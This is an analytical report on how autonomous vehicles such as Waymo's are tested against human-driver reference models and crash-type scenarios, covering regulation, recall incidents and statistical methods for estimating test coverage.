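Waymo's researchers fitted this line to recordings of human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. With an invented intercept of 0.3 seconds and slope of 0.5, for example, the model responds after 0.5 seconds if a car swerves across in 0.4 seconds, and after 1.3 seconds if the car takes two seconds to drift across. Lowering the intercept makes every response faster and the pass mark stricter. Kusano and colleagues use a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, because collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to cause serious injury.

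Waymo also gives the model an advantage over human drivers by simulating it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeping the best result. A real driver has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out, and no real driver pays attention all the time. In reconstructions of fatal collisions, NIEON eliminated 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react to someone else's surprising action.

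### Building Waymo's test set

Waymo uses NIEON in its Collision Avoidance Testing programme, which tests how its vehicles respond to conflicts started by other road users. Engineers first combine types of road user, starting positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic controls. They drop combinations that lie outside the operational design domain or cannot lead to a conflict. They then note features that could make the remaining situations harder, such as a steep slope, low sun or a parked van blocking the view.

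Recorded crashes and traffic help them to complete and check this list:

| Source | Main use |
|---|---|
| US crash databases, including FARS and CRSS | Checking that the list covers every known type of crash |
| SHRP 2 and dashcam recordings | Movements before crashes and near-crashes, including unreported ones |
| Waymo's own vehicles | The behaviour of surrounding traffic, and conflicts missing from the list |

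Waymo therefore starts from a systematic list of possible conflicts instead of a ranking of crashes.

The fleet data were especially important when Waymo was preparing to expand from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Its vehicles encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as around Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders passed close by at speed 17 times as often. Engineers added tests in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery lorry. A national crash type such as "pedestrian crossing" covers some of these events but would not have led anyone to test them separately.

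Waymo also reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which its vehicle was the responder. The simulations were based on moments when a test driver had taken over from the system on the road. The test set did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%), and 46 of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Engineers added tests for the missing events. The set was therefore fairly complete before the review, but it still had gaps, even though an experienced developer had built it from several sources.

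### How a Waymo vehicle passes

Kusano and colleagues sort the tests into 35 safety groups, based on the type of conflict and the other road user involved. One group, for example, contains vehicles that cut across from the side, whether they are turning left, turning right or going straight. In every group, the Waymo vehicle must do at least as well as NIEON on two measures:

- The first is the number of collisions. It excludes collisions in which the Waymo vehicle is stationary or in which the only impact is to its rear.
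- The second is the number of serious-injury events. A collision counts as one if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5% for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or 10% for any other pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist.

The vehicle must also match the model across all tests with other vehicles, and separately across all tests with pedestrians and cyclists. This prevents good results with cars from offsetting poor results with pedestrians.

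Comparing crash totals within a group can still hide poor results. Suppose NIEON crashes in 60 of a group's 400 tests and the Waymo vehicle crashes in 55. The vehicle passes, even if NIEON avoided a crash in 20 of those 55 tests. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat NIEON in every test, partly because NIEON always gets the best of its three manoeuvres. Not requiring this is reasonable for the overall decision, but the 20 crashes could reveal a specific weakness, so engineers should examine them even when the vehicle passes.

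Tests that are too easy or impossible are of little use for comparing the Waymo vehicle with the NIEON model, because both will usually get the same result. To check difficulty, engineers rerun NIEON with several response times. If a slower version crashes about as often as a faster one, the tests in that group don't separate good responses from poor ones, and engineers add more tests. They do this without looking at the Waymo vehicle's results, which makes it harder to choose tests that favor the vehicle.

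### Checking the simulator on a track

Waymo runs all the scored tests in simulation. Most use sensor data that its staff recorded on a test track with real vehicles, people or dummies. Engineers can then change the speeds or positions to make the conflict more urgent. For situations too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as a high-speed crash or a conflict with a tram, they also simulate the sensor data. When they ran the full evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision results rarely changed by more than 1.5%.

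Before each new driverless service starts, Waymo repeats about 70 of the tests on a track with the same software. A specialist sits behind the wheel but lets the system continue even if it is about to hit something. The simulator passes if it predicts at least as many collisions as occur on the track, and if the simulated vehicle is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. A simulated vehicle that is further ahead has usually braked later or less, so errors in this direction make the software look worse in simulation than on the track.

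For safety, these track tests use soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies, so they are a useful check on 48% of the simulated tests but provide much less evidence about the other 52%, which involve vehicles. A simulator could be accurate for a pedestrian at 20 mph and still be inaccurate for a car that runs a red light at 50 mph.

### What Waymo reported

Waymo ran more than 13,000 tests for San Francisco and central Phoenix. Its vehicle met the pass mark for both collisions and serious-injury events. Waymo also repeated the whole set in simulated light fog, because its vehicles would operate in those conditions. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reports that the company's system outperformed the model of an always-attentive driver in simulation.

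Kusano and colleagues describe their method but do not publish the number of collisions in each group or the intercepts they used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how narrowly the vehicle passed or whether a slightly faster reference driver would have changed the result.

One of Waymo's examples shows why collision counts can mislead. In a group of simulated tests with pedestrians crossing in front of the vehicle, a new software version had more collisions than the previous one. The older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the group still met the pass mark. This may have been the right decision, because braking can put a vehicle in a pedestrian's path at the wrong moment even if it is the safer habit in general. The evaluation therefore relied partly on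 engineers' judgement.

The programme's designers acknowledge several limits. It tests only how the vehicle responds to conflicts that others start, so it cannot show how often the vehicle would start one itself. It excludes faults such as a failed sensor, which Waymo examines separately. The tests are not weighted by how often each situation occurs, so nobody can convert the results into crashes per mile. The programme also does not estimate the risk that a vehicle swerves away from one car and is then hit by another.

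### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They excluded those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside Waymo's mapped area, which left 72 to simulate.

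An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash without knowing what the study was for. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with the Waymo software. Because the software might drive more slowly than the human had, they adjusted the Waymo vehicle's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other driver never tried to avoid the crash, even if the real one had. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

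| Waymo software replaced | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| The responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or pulled out in front of other traffic. The software avoided these crashes by driving normally, without emergency braking or steering. This is a benefit, because those mistakes killed people. The result for initiators is still less impressive than it looks, because a test based on human mistakes cannot measure how often the software would make different ones.

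The responder results are a better test of how the vehicle handles an emergency. It avoided all ten collisions with pedestrians who had crossed its path or were in its lane. In the four crashes that it made less severe, another driver or a motorcyclist turned left in front of it. In one of these, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, the responder was hit from behind, once while waiting at a red light.

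With only 39 cases, a 95% interval around the 82% runs from about 67% to 91%. This interval does not include other uncertainties. Each crash had only one reconstruction, most had no surrounding traffic, and the simulated sensors always performed at their average level. Scanlon and colleagues note that some of the avoided junction crashes were close calls, so small differences in speed or position might have changed the result.

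The choice of crashes matters here too, but in the opposite way from the Chalmers study, which included only human drivers who had avoided a crash. Everyone in the Chandler sample had been in a fatal crash, so beating them is a lower standard than beating an attentive driver, who would have avoided many of those crashes. Waymo's later comparisons with NIEON address this problem.

### What the rules require in late 2026

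Regulation 157 specifies critical scenarios for manufacturers to consider and sets numerical limits for some of them. Newer UN rules rely more on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation that other countries, such as the United States and China, can write into their own law. They were due to take effect in late July 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first ever global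 rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) by ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, present a safety case, and monitor vehicles after launch. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on the same site.

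Under this approach, a manufacturer is much freer to choose its scenarios and pass marks, and the authority has to decide whether the evidence is convincing. A company could submit a programme like Waymo's as part of its case. This flexibility is useful because no single list of scenarios would suit both a motorway lorry and a city taxi. But it also makes companies harder to compare, since each can choose its own reference driver, and the Chalmers study shows that two models of a "careful" driver can differ by more than a second. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

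The European Union combines the two approaches. Its Regulation 2022/1426, which covers vehicles that need no driver within their operational design domain, lists traffic scenarios and also requires authorities to assess the manufacturer's safety documentation and management. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) explains that both this regulation and Regulation 157 define acceptable risk by comparison with a competent and careful human driver. But the comparison could use crash statistics, traffic violations or effects on traffic flow, and a vehicle that does well on one of these might do badly on another.

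Britain has a similar standard. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed two routes to authorisation, one of them through type approval (*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then required the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not include a list of test scenarios or a driver model.

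In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking approval before sale. NHTSA's scenario descriptions are research, and vehicles do not have to pass tests based on them. ERTICO lists the United States and China among the supporters of the new UN framework, but their support alone does not make a safety case compulsory in either country.

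Consumer rating programmes rely heavily on set scenarios, mainly to test driver-assistance systems. Olleja reported in a 2024 thesis that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, was considering simulations of the seconds before a crash. Such ratings could show how well a car brakes for a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle, but they assume that a person is responsible for the rest of the driving.

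## Crashes that lists of human crash types leave out

Tests based on human crashes are most useful if autonomous vehicles get into trouble in the same situations as people. Crash reports from California and, since 2021, from the whole United States can be used to check whether they do. Autonomous vehicles have many of the same types of crash, but usually because someone else hits them. Several of their most worrying failures are not on any list of human crash types, in some cases because there was no collision.

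### Hit from behind

California began requiring companies in 2014 to report every crash of an automated test vehicle, however slight, and the miles the vehicles drove. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) used the reports up to March 2020. In 73% of the crashes in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind. This happened 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for SHRP 2 drivers after weighting for age. The SHRP 2 data are a much fairer comparison than police data because they also include bumps that cause no damage.

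Part of the gap comes from where the vehicles drove. Only Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had more than four such crashes. The table gives the number per million miles:

| Vehicles | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All automated test vehicles | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Cruise, mostly in central San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
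| SHRP 2, all areas | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| SHRP 2, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| SHRP 2, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

Waymo's rate is nearly three times that of SHRP 2 drivers overall, but only about 1.4 times their rate in business and industrial areas, which are the closest match to Mountain View. A difference that small could be due to chance. Cruise's rate is 12 times the human rate overall and just under seven times the rate for urban driving. The gap is still large, but the urban figure is based on only about five crashes, and Goodall notes that few places are as dense as central San Francisco.

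Goodall also separated crashes in which the automated vehicle was moving from those in which it had stopped. Other vehicles hit moving automated vehicles 8.4 times per million miles, not significantly more often than they hit SHRP 2 drivers in urban areas (6.9) or business areas (6.5). They hit stopped automated vehicles 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for SHRP 2 drivers in business areas and none in urban areas. Goodall concludes that if the automated vehicles' behaviour contributes to these crashes, the reason is more likely to be when and where they stop than how hard they brake. For example, a driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may hit one that stops completely.

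Some of the difference may have a simpler explanation. A car waiting at a light covers no distance, but another vehicle can still hit it. So a fleet that spends more of its time in queues will have more of these crashes per mile, even if its cars stop exactly where a person would.

Tests of the "lead vehicle stopped" crash type usually put the automated vehicle behind the stopped car. A vehicle could pass all of them and still stop in places that surprise the drivers behind it. Engineers could test for this by comparing where it stops with where people stop at the same junctions, or by simulating drivers behind it who expect it to keep moving.

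### The same types, but a different role

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, sorted 322 California crashes from 2018 to January 2024 using NHTSA's 2019 typology. The crashes fell into 24 of its 36 scenarios. "Lead vehicle stopped" was the most common, as it is for human drivers, but it made up 33% of the crashes, twice its share in the 2004 police data. The four groups that account for about 85% of human crashes compare like this:

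| Crash type group | Human drivers, US, 2004 | Automated vehicles, California, 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 29% | 59% |
| Crossing paths | 24% | 5% |
| Run-off-road | 20% | 0% |
| Lane change | 12% | 12% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. California's reports include very minor collisions, many of them rear-end, and Li and colleagues kept only crashes with two parties, which probably removed some run-off-road crashes. There were only 17 crossing-path crashes, but they tended to be more severe, and about 40% caused at least moderate damage to the automated vehicle. The mix of crashes was also changing, and by 2023 more than 20% of the year's crashes involved cyclists, other non-motorised vehicles or objects.

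Most of these vehicles had a person at the wheel. For driverless service, the best comparison by crash type comes from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the reports that companies must send to NHTSA and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo vehicles had 64 of these from 2021 to 2024, in about 50 million miles. The human figures cover police-reported crashes in the same areas, without motorways:

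| Crash type | Driverless Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Side-on or at an angle | 36% | 29% |
| Front-to-rear | 30% | 31% |
| Sideswipe | 14% | 19% |
| With a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 8% | 5% |
| Head-on | 5% | 3% |
| Other | 8% | 13% |

Waymo's crashes now fall into much the same types as human drivers' crashes, but they differ in who hits whom. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo vehicle 13 times, and the Waymo vehicle hit the car ahead twice. Per mile, Waymo vehicles rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo vehicles 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but the 95% interval just includes no difference. This result is better than Goodall's, though the two studies cover different years and count different crashes.

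The share of each crash type also depends on which crashes are counted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them (62%), another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Teoh and colleagues found a much lower share of rear-end crashes. This may be partly because they usually excluded crashes in which someone complained of pain but left the scene, and rear-end crashes often cause neck pain.

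The mix of crash types also differs between companies. In the IIHS data, side-on crashes made up 29% of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes but 17% of Waymo's, and crashes while reversing made up 12% of Cruise's and 2% of Waymo's. The numbers are small, and Cruise drove mainly in San Francisco. Even so, a developer should not assume that its vehicles will have the same mix of crashes as another company's.

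### What the 94% figure means

The Washington Traffic Safety Commission, a state agency, calls driver error the "critical reason" for about 94% of crashes. Supporters of autonomous vehicles often put this less carefully and say that human error causes 94% of crashes. If that were literally true, a list of human crashes would consist mostly of problems that automation removes.

The figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, for which NHTSA investigated more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007. These were fairly serious crashes, in which at least one vehicle needed towing and someone called emergency medical services. Investigators assigned each one a single critical reason, usually the last failure in the chain of events before the crash.

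Suppose a driver with worn tyres takes an unlit bend slightly too fast and slides off the road. If the investigators choose speed as the critical reason, the crash counts towards the 94%, although better tyres or a street light might also have prevented it. Their choice does not mean that the driver was to blame or that speed was the only cause. Researchers also cannot tell from the critical reason how many crashes automation would prevent, because an automated vehicle that took the bend at the same speed might slide off as well.

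IIHS researchers used the same survey to estimate that number. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how they sorted drivers' errors into five categories. The shares below, from Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, add up to more than 100%, presumably because some crashes involve several kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Example | Share of crashes |
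|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction | 24% |
| Predicting | Misjudging another car's speed | 17% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding | 39% |
| Execution and performance | Steering too sharply to avoid something | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Drunkenness, falling asleep | 10% |

The researchers imagined that every vehicle on the road was automated, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. They assumed that these vehicles would prevent crashes caused only by sensing and perceiving errors, and those caused by incapacitation, which together make up about a third of the total. IIHS now gives 23% for the first group, while early news reports gave 24%. The other two-thirds might still happen unless developers also programmed the vehicles to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

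Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition that includes industry companies, objected on the same day. PAVE (2020) argued that developers already program vehicles never to speed or break traffic laws. It attributed another 38% of crashes to such violations, which would bring the total prevented to 72%. According to Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*, the coalition also said that automated vehicles have a huge advantage over people in execution.

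PAVE is right that a third is far too low for a vehicle that always obeys the law, and IIHS never presented it as an upper limit. But PAVE's 72% is optimistic because it assumes that obeying the law would prevent every crash in which someone broke it, and some of those drivers also misjudged a gap or steered badly. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, Waymo later had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. This is closer to PAVE's figure, but it comes from one company on roads still full of human drivers.

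Both estimates also leave out any new crashes that automated vehicles might cause. Nobody could have estimated those from the survey, because all its drivers were human.

### Stopping in the wrong place and setting off at the wrong time

In October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo vehicle onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it was not approved for motorways. According to Understanding AI, it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

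The Waymo vehicle did not collide with anything, so a coder who looked only at the vehicles that did might record a lane-change crash between two human drivers. Engineers could test for this problem by routing a vehicle beyond its operational design domain and checking where it stops. The vehicle should fail the test if it stops in a live lane when it could have reached a safer place.

The best-known failure of this kind happened in San Francisco in 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ended up on top of her. The Cruise car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October.

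A list of human crashes would suggest a test with a pedestrian in the lane, but most such tests end when the car stops or hits the dummy. A pre-crash scenario also ends at the impact, so it leaves out what the car does next. To catch Cruise's failure, engineers would have had to leave a dummy under the car after the impact and check that the car stayed still.

Staying still after a collision can also be wrong. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo vehicle, which braked but ran over his foot. It stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. A car programmed never to move after a collision would pass a test based on Cruise's failure but would still stay on the teenager's foot. Engineers therefore need to test both situations and measure how quickly the car gets help from a person who can decide what to do.

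Waymo's vehicles have also started moving at the wrong time near school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo vehicle drove around such a bus, close to children who were getting off.

Waymo explained a series of such incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations but no collisions.

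A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this fault. The test needs to run until the bus retracts its arm, ideally with other traffic moving around the waiting car. Engineers also need to repeat it after each update, because the feature already existed and caused the problem only when combined with the new predictions.

The software fix did not prevent another kind of failure in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes how a driverless Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

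Testing the driving software alone could not have exposed this mistake. Engineers would have to include the remote workers in the test, or deliberately give the car a wrong answer and check whether it sets off despite what its cameras detect. The standard for passing also matters, because five human drivers drove past the same bus. The Waymo vehicle might therefore have passed a test that compared it with ordinary drivers, but it would have failed one based on the law.

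### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in anyway. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept the vehicles off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

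The human typology might classify the result as a loss of control or a non-collision incident, but an engineer would not know from either label to include water in the test. A useful test would vary the water depth and the road's speed limit, and require the car to stop if it cannot determine whether it can get through. The speed limit matters because the recall concerns faster roads, so a car might have passed the same test on a 25 mph street.

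Autonomous vehicles had problems with closed motorway lanes twice in one year. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

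*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In another incident, a Waymo vehicle tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned the company's driverless vehicles from its motorways, and Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide. In November it recalled all 4,488 vehicles because of the closed-lane incidents. A second recall that month covered vehicles that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand.

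Tests for these failures should include temporary instructions that contradict the map, lane markings or traffic lights. Engineers could close a lane with a complete row of cones, then remove some of them or leave only a sign at the ramp. They could also have two police cars slow traffic across all lanes, and have an officer hold the vehicle at a green light for a minute or more. To pass, the vehicle would have to stay out of the closed lane, behind the police cars and at the light, even if the path ahead was clear.

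### Hazard analysis and fleet data

Developers can reply that lists of human crash types are only a starting point, and NHTSA's research scenarios and Waymo's collision avoidance tests already go beyond them. But these Waymo tests cover only conflicts that other road users start, so other checks would be needed to detect a Waymo vehicle that drives past a stopped school bus.

One way to find such failures in advance is hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could cause harm. In a common version, they take a command that the software can give and consider what would happen if it came at the wrong time, or not at all. For the command to set off after a stop, three of the possible errors match real incidents:

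| Error | Incident |
|---|---|
| The car sets off when it should stay still | The Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath |
| The car sets off too early | Waymo vehicles left before the school bus had retracted its stop arm |
| The car sets off too late | A Waymo vehicle stayed on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes |

Engineers could have listed all three errors without any crash data, but the right-hand column is much easier to fill in after the crashes. A full analysis would cover hundreds of commands in many settings, and engineers would still have to judge which errors were likely enough to test. They might have listed "sets off too early" without thinking of a feature meant to help buses.

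Fleet data can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Waymo found its first known school-bus incident of this kind, on 22 September 2025, by monitoring its vehicles. In October its engineers noticed that such incidents were becoming more frequent and traced the cause, and by 17 November every affected vehicle had the new software. Eight weeks is quick for a car recall, but at the roughly two million miles a week that NHTSA reported at the time, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that period. Monitoring therefore limits how often a failure recurs, but only after the vehicles have exposed people to it.

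Monitoring can also miss failures. If the log of the January incident in Austin had contained only the remote worker's answer, the incident would have looked like an ordinary drive past a parked bus. The bus had its own cameras, and the school district reported several incidents to the authorities.

It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. NHTSA began a review of the school-bus remedy in November 2026. Its *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. This is worrying but does not prove that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer and the fleet was growing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI failures.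 That is encouraging, but police do not see every offence. A better measure would be the rate of illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses that Waymo vehicles met, before and after the fix.

The objection that human crash lists are too narrow is therefore much weaker when engineers also use hazard analysis and fleet data. Engineers may still miss some hazards, though, and fixing one incident may not prevent similar ones. For example, Waymo had known since at least June that its vehicles were entering closed lanes, and they were still doing so in November. Before returning its vehicles to motorways, Waymo could test them on closures that its engineers had not used to develop the fix, with different signs, missing cones and unfamiliar road layouts.

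## What passing the tests shows about safety on the road

A vehicle's overall crash rate is a sum over all the situations it meets, tested or not:

crash rate = Σ (eᵢ × pᵢ) + u

Here eᵢ, the exposure to situation i, is the number of times the vehicle meets it per million miles, and pᵢ is the chance of a crash each time. The last term, u, is the crash rate from everything the tests leave out. If a vehicle meets 10,000 cut-ins per million miles and has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing each time, cut-ins add 0.01 crashes per million miles.

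Tests provide evidence only about pᵢ. Analysts seldom know the other values, so it is easier to start from human crashes and ask what would change. Suppose the tests cover the four crash type groups that hold 84% of human crashes, and that the vehicle avoids 90% of those crashes. For every 100 crashes that human drivers would have over the same distance:

| | Tested types | Everything else | Total |
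|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Vehicle, if it matches humans elsewhere | 8.4 | 16 | 24 |
| Vehicle, if it is three times worse elsewhere | 8.4 | 48 | 56 |

The same test results are therefore compatible with a crash rate of 24% or 56% of the human rate. Crashes that only machines have would add to either figure. Ten of them for every 100 human crashes would raise the rates to 34% and 66%. To reach the human rate, the vehicle would have to crash almost six times as often as people do in the untested types, or have about 76 machine-only crashes for every 100 human crashes.

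Better test results soon stop reducing crashes by much. If the vehicle avoided 99% of the tested crashes instead of 90%, the first total would fall only from 24 to 17, because the 16 untested crashes would remain.

The 90% figure is also an assumption. The four groups are very broad, so a test set may represent only some of the crashes in each. If it represents half of them and the vehicle does no better than human drivers in the other half, the total is 62. Exposure can also change. A vehicle that often stops where the drivers behind don't expect it to will face more rear-end conflicts than a human driver, even if it handles each one as well as a human would.

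### Measuring coverage

A test set's coverage is the share of the situations a vehicle will meet that the set represents. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of those situations, so researchers measure narrower things. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose four measures, one for checking recorded scenarios against the operational design domain and three for checking whether the scenarios account for everything in the recordings.

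The first uses tags, such as "lorry" or "darkness". Engineers decide how many examples they want of each tag in each scenario category, then count how far they have got. Extra examples of a common combination do not make up for a missing one. Suppose they want ten examples of each combination here:

| | Darkness | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 40 | 10 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 5 | 0 |

They have 25 of the 40 examples they wanted (10 + 10 + 5 + 0), so coverage is 63%, although they have 55 examples in all.

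The other measures give the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario, the share of relevant road users who belong to one, and a combination of the two. De Gelder and colleagues tried all four measures on drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from the recordings. With 18 tags and a target of ten examples, tag coverage was 100%. None of the tags concerned weather or lighting, so the result doesn't measure coverage of rain or darkness.

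The ten categories covered only about 75% of the moments. In the rest, either nobody else was nearby or no one was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%, but a test engineer could do almost nothing with that category. The same is true of "non-collision incident" in NHTSA's 2007 typology.

Labelling recordings by hand takes a lot of work. *SCOUT* (2025) describes a small model that estimates scenario coverage from information the driving software already calculates. The researchers trained it to imitate a larger AI model, itself trained on human labels in the style of SHRP 2, and tried it on 90,000 real driving scenes. It kept most of the larger model's accuracy with much less computation. But if the driving software fails to detect something, a model that relies on the same information may miss it too.

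Waymo reviewed simulated collisions and found that a quarter of them were missing from its test set. This review is a better guide to gaps in the tests than any percentage of tags, because it started from events on the road. But it could reveal only gaps involving situations the fleet had already encountered.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate how much is still missing with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, drawing on work by Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds appear only once among them, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%.

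This is because an event picked at random from the 1,000 has a 4% chance of being the only one of its kind. If it is, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999.

The same reasoning applies to kinds that have been seen but are rare. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) defines the total probability of all the kinds that have appeared a given number of times. If 30 kinds have appeared twice, they account for 60 events, so there is about a 6% chance that the next event will be of a kind seen only once before. An engineer who wants at least two examples of a situation before relying on the vehicle's performance in it would put the gap at 10% rather than 4%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea of a minimum number of examples for machine-learning systems in general.

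According to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, standard results allow the estimate to be off by roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events. For 1,000 events, that is about three percentage points, although the actual error may be smaller.

It also depends on assumptions that driving often breaks:

- The events must be independent. If one storm sends 20 vehicles into floodwater, a rare kind of event appears 20 times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low.
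- The next event must come from the same mix as the earlier ones. A new city, a new season or a software update can change the mix.
- Analysts must be able to tell the kinds apart. If they sort everything into 37 broad scenarios, very few will appear only once, and the estimate will be close to zero however many surprises are left.

Even a perfect estimate would not show how harmful the new events will be, because the 4% could consist of odd parking manoeuvres or fatal crashes.

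*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs before it is likely to contain every category above a chosen frequency. If a category makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, the chance of missing it in n scenarios is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 scenarios. Finding all ten of ten equally rare categories with 95% confidence would take about 5,300 scenarios.

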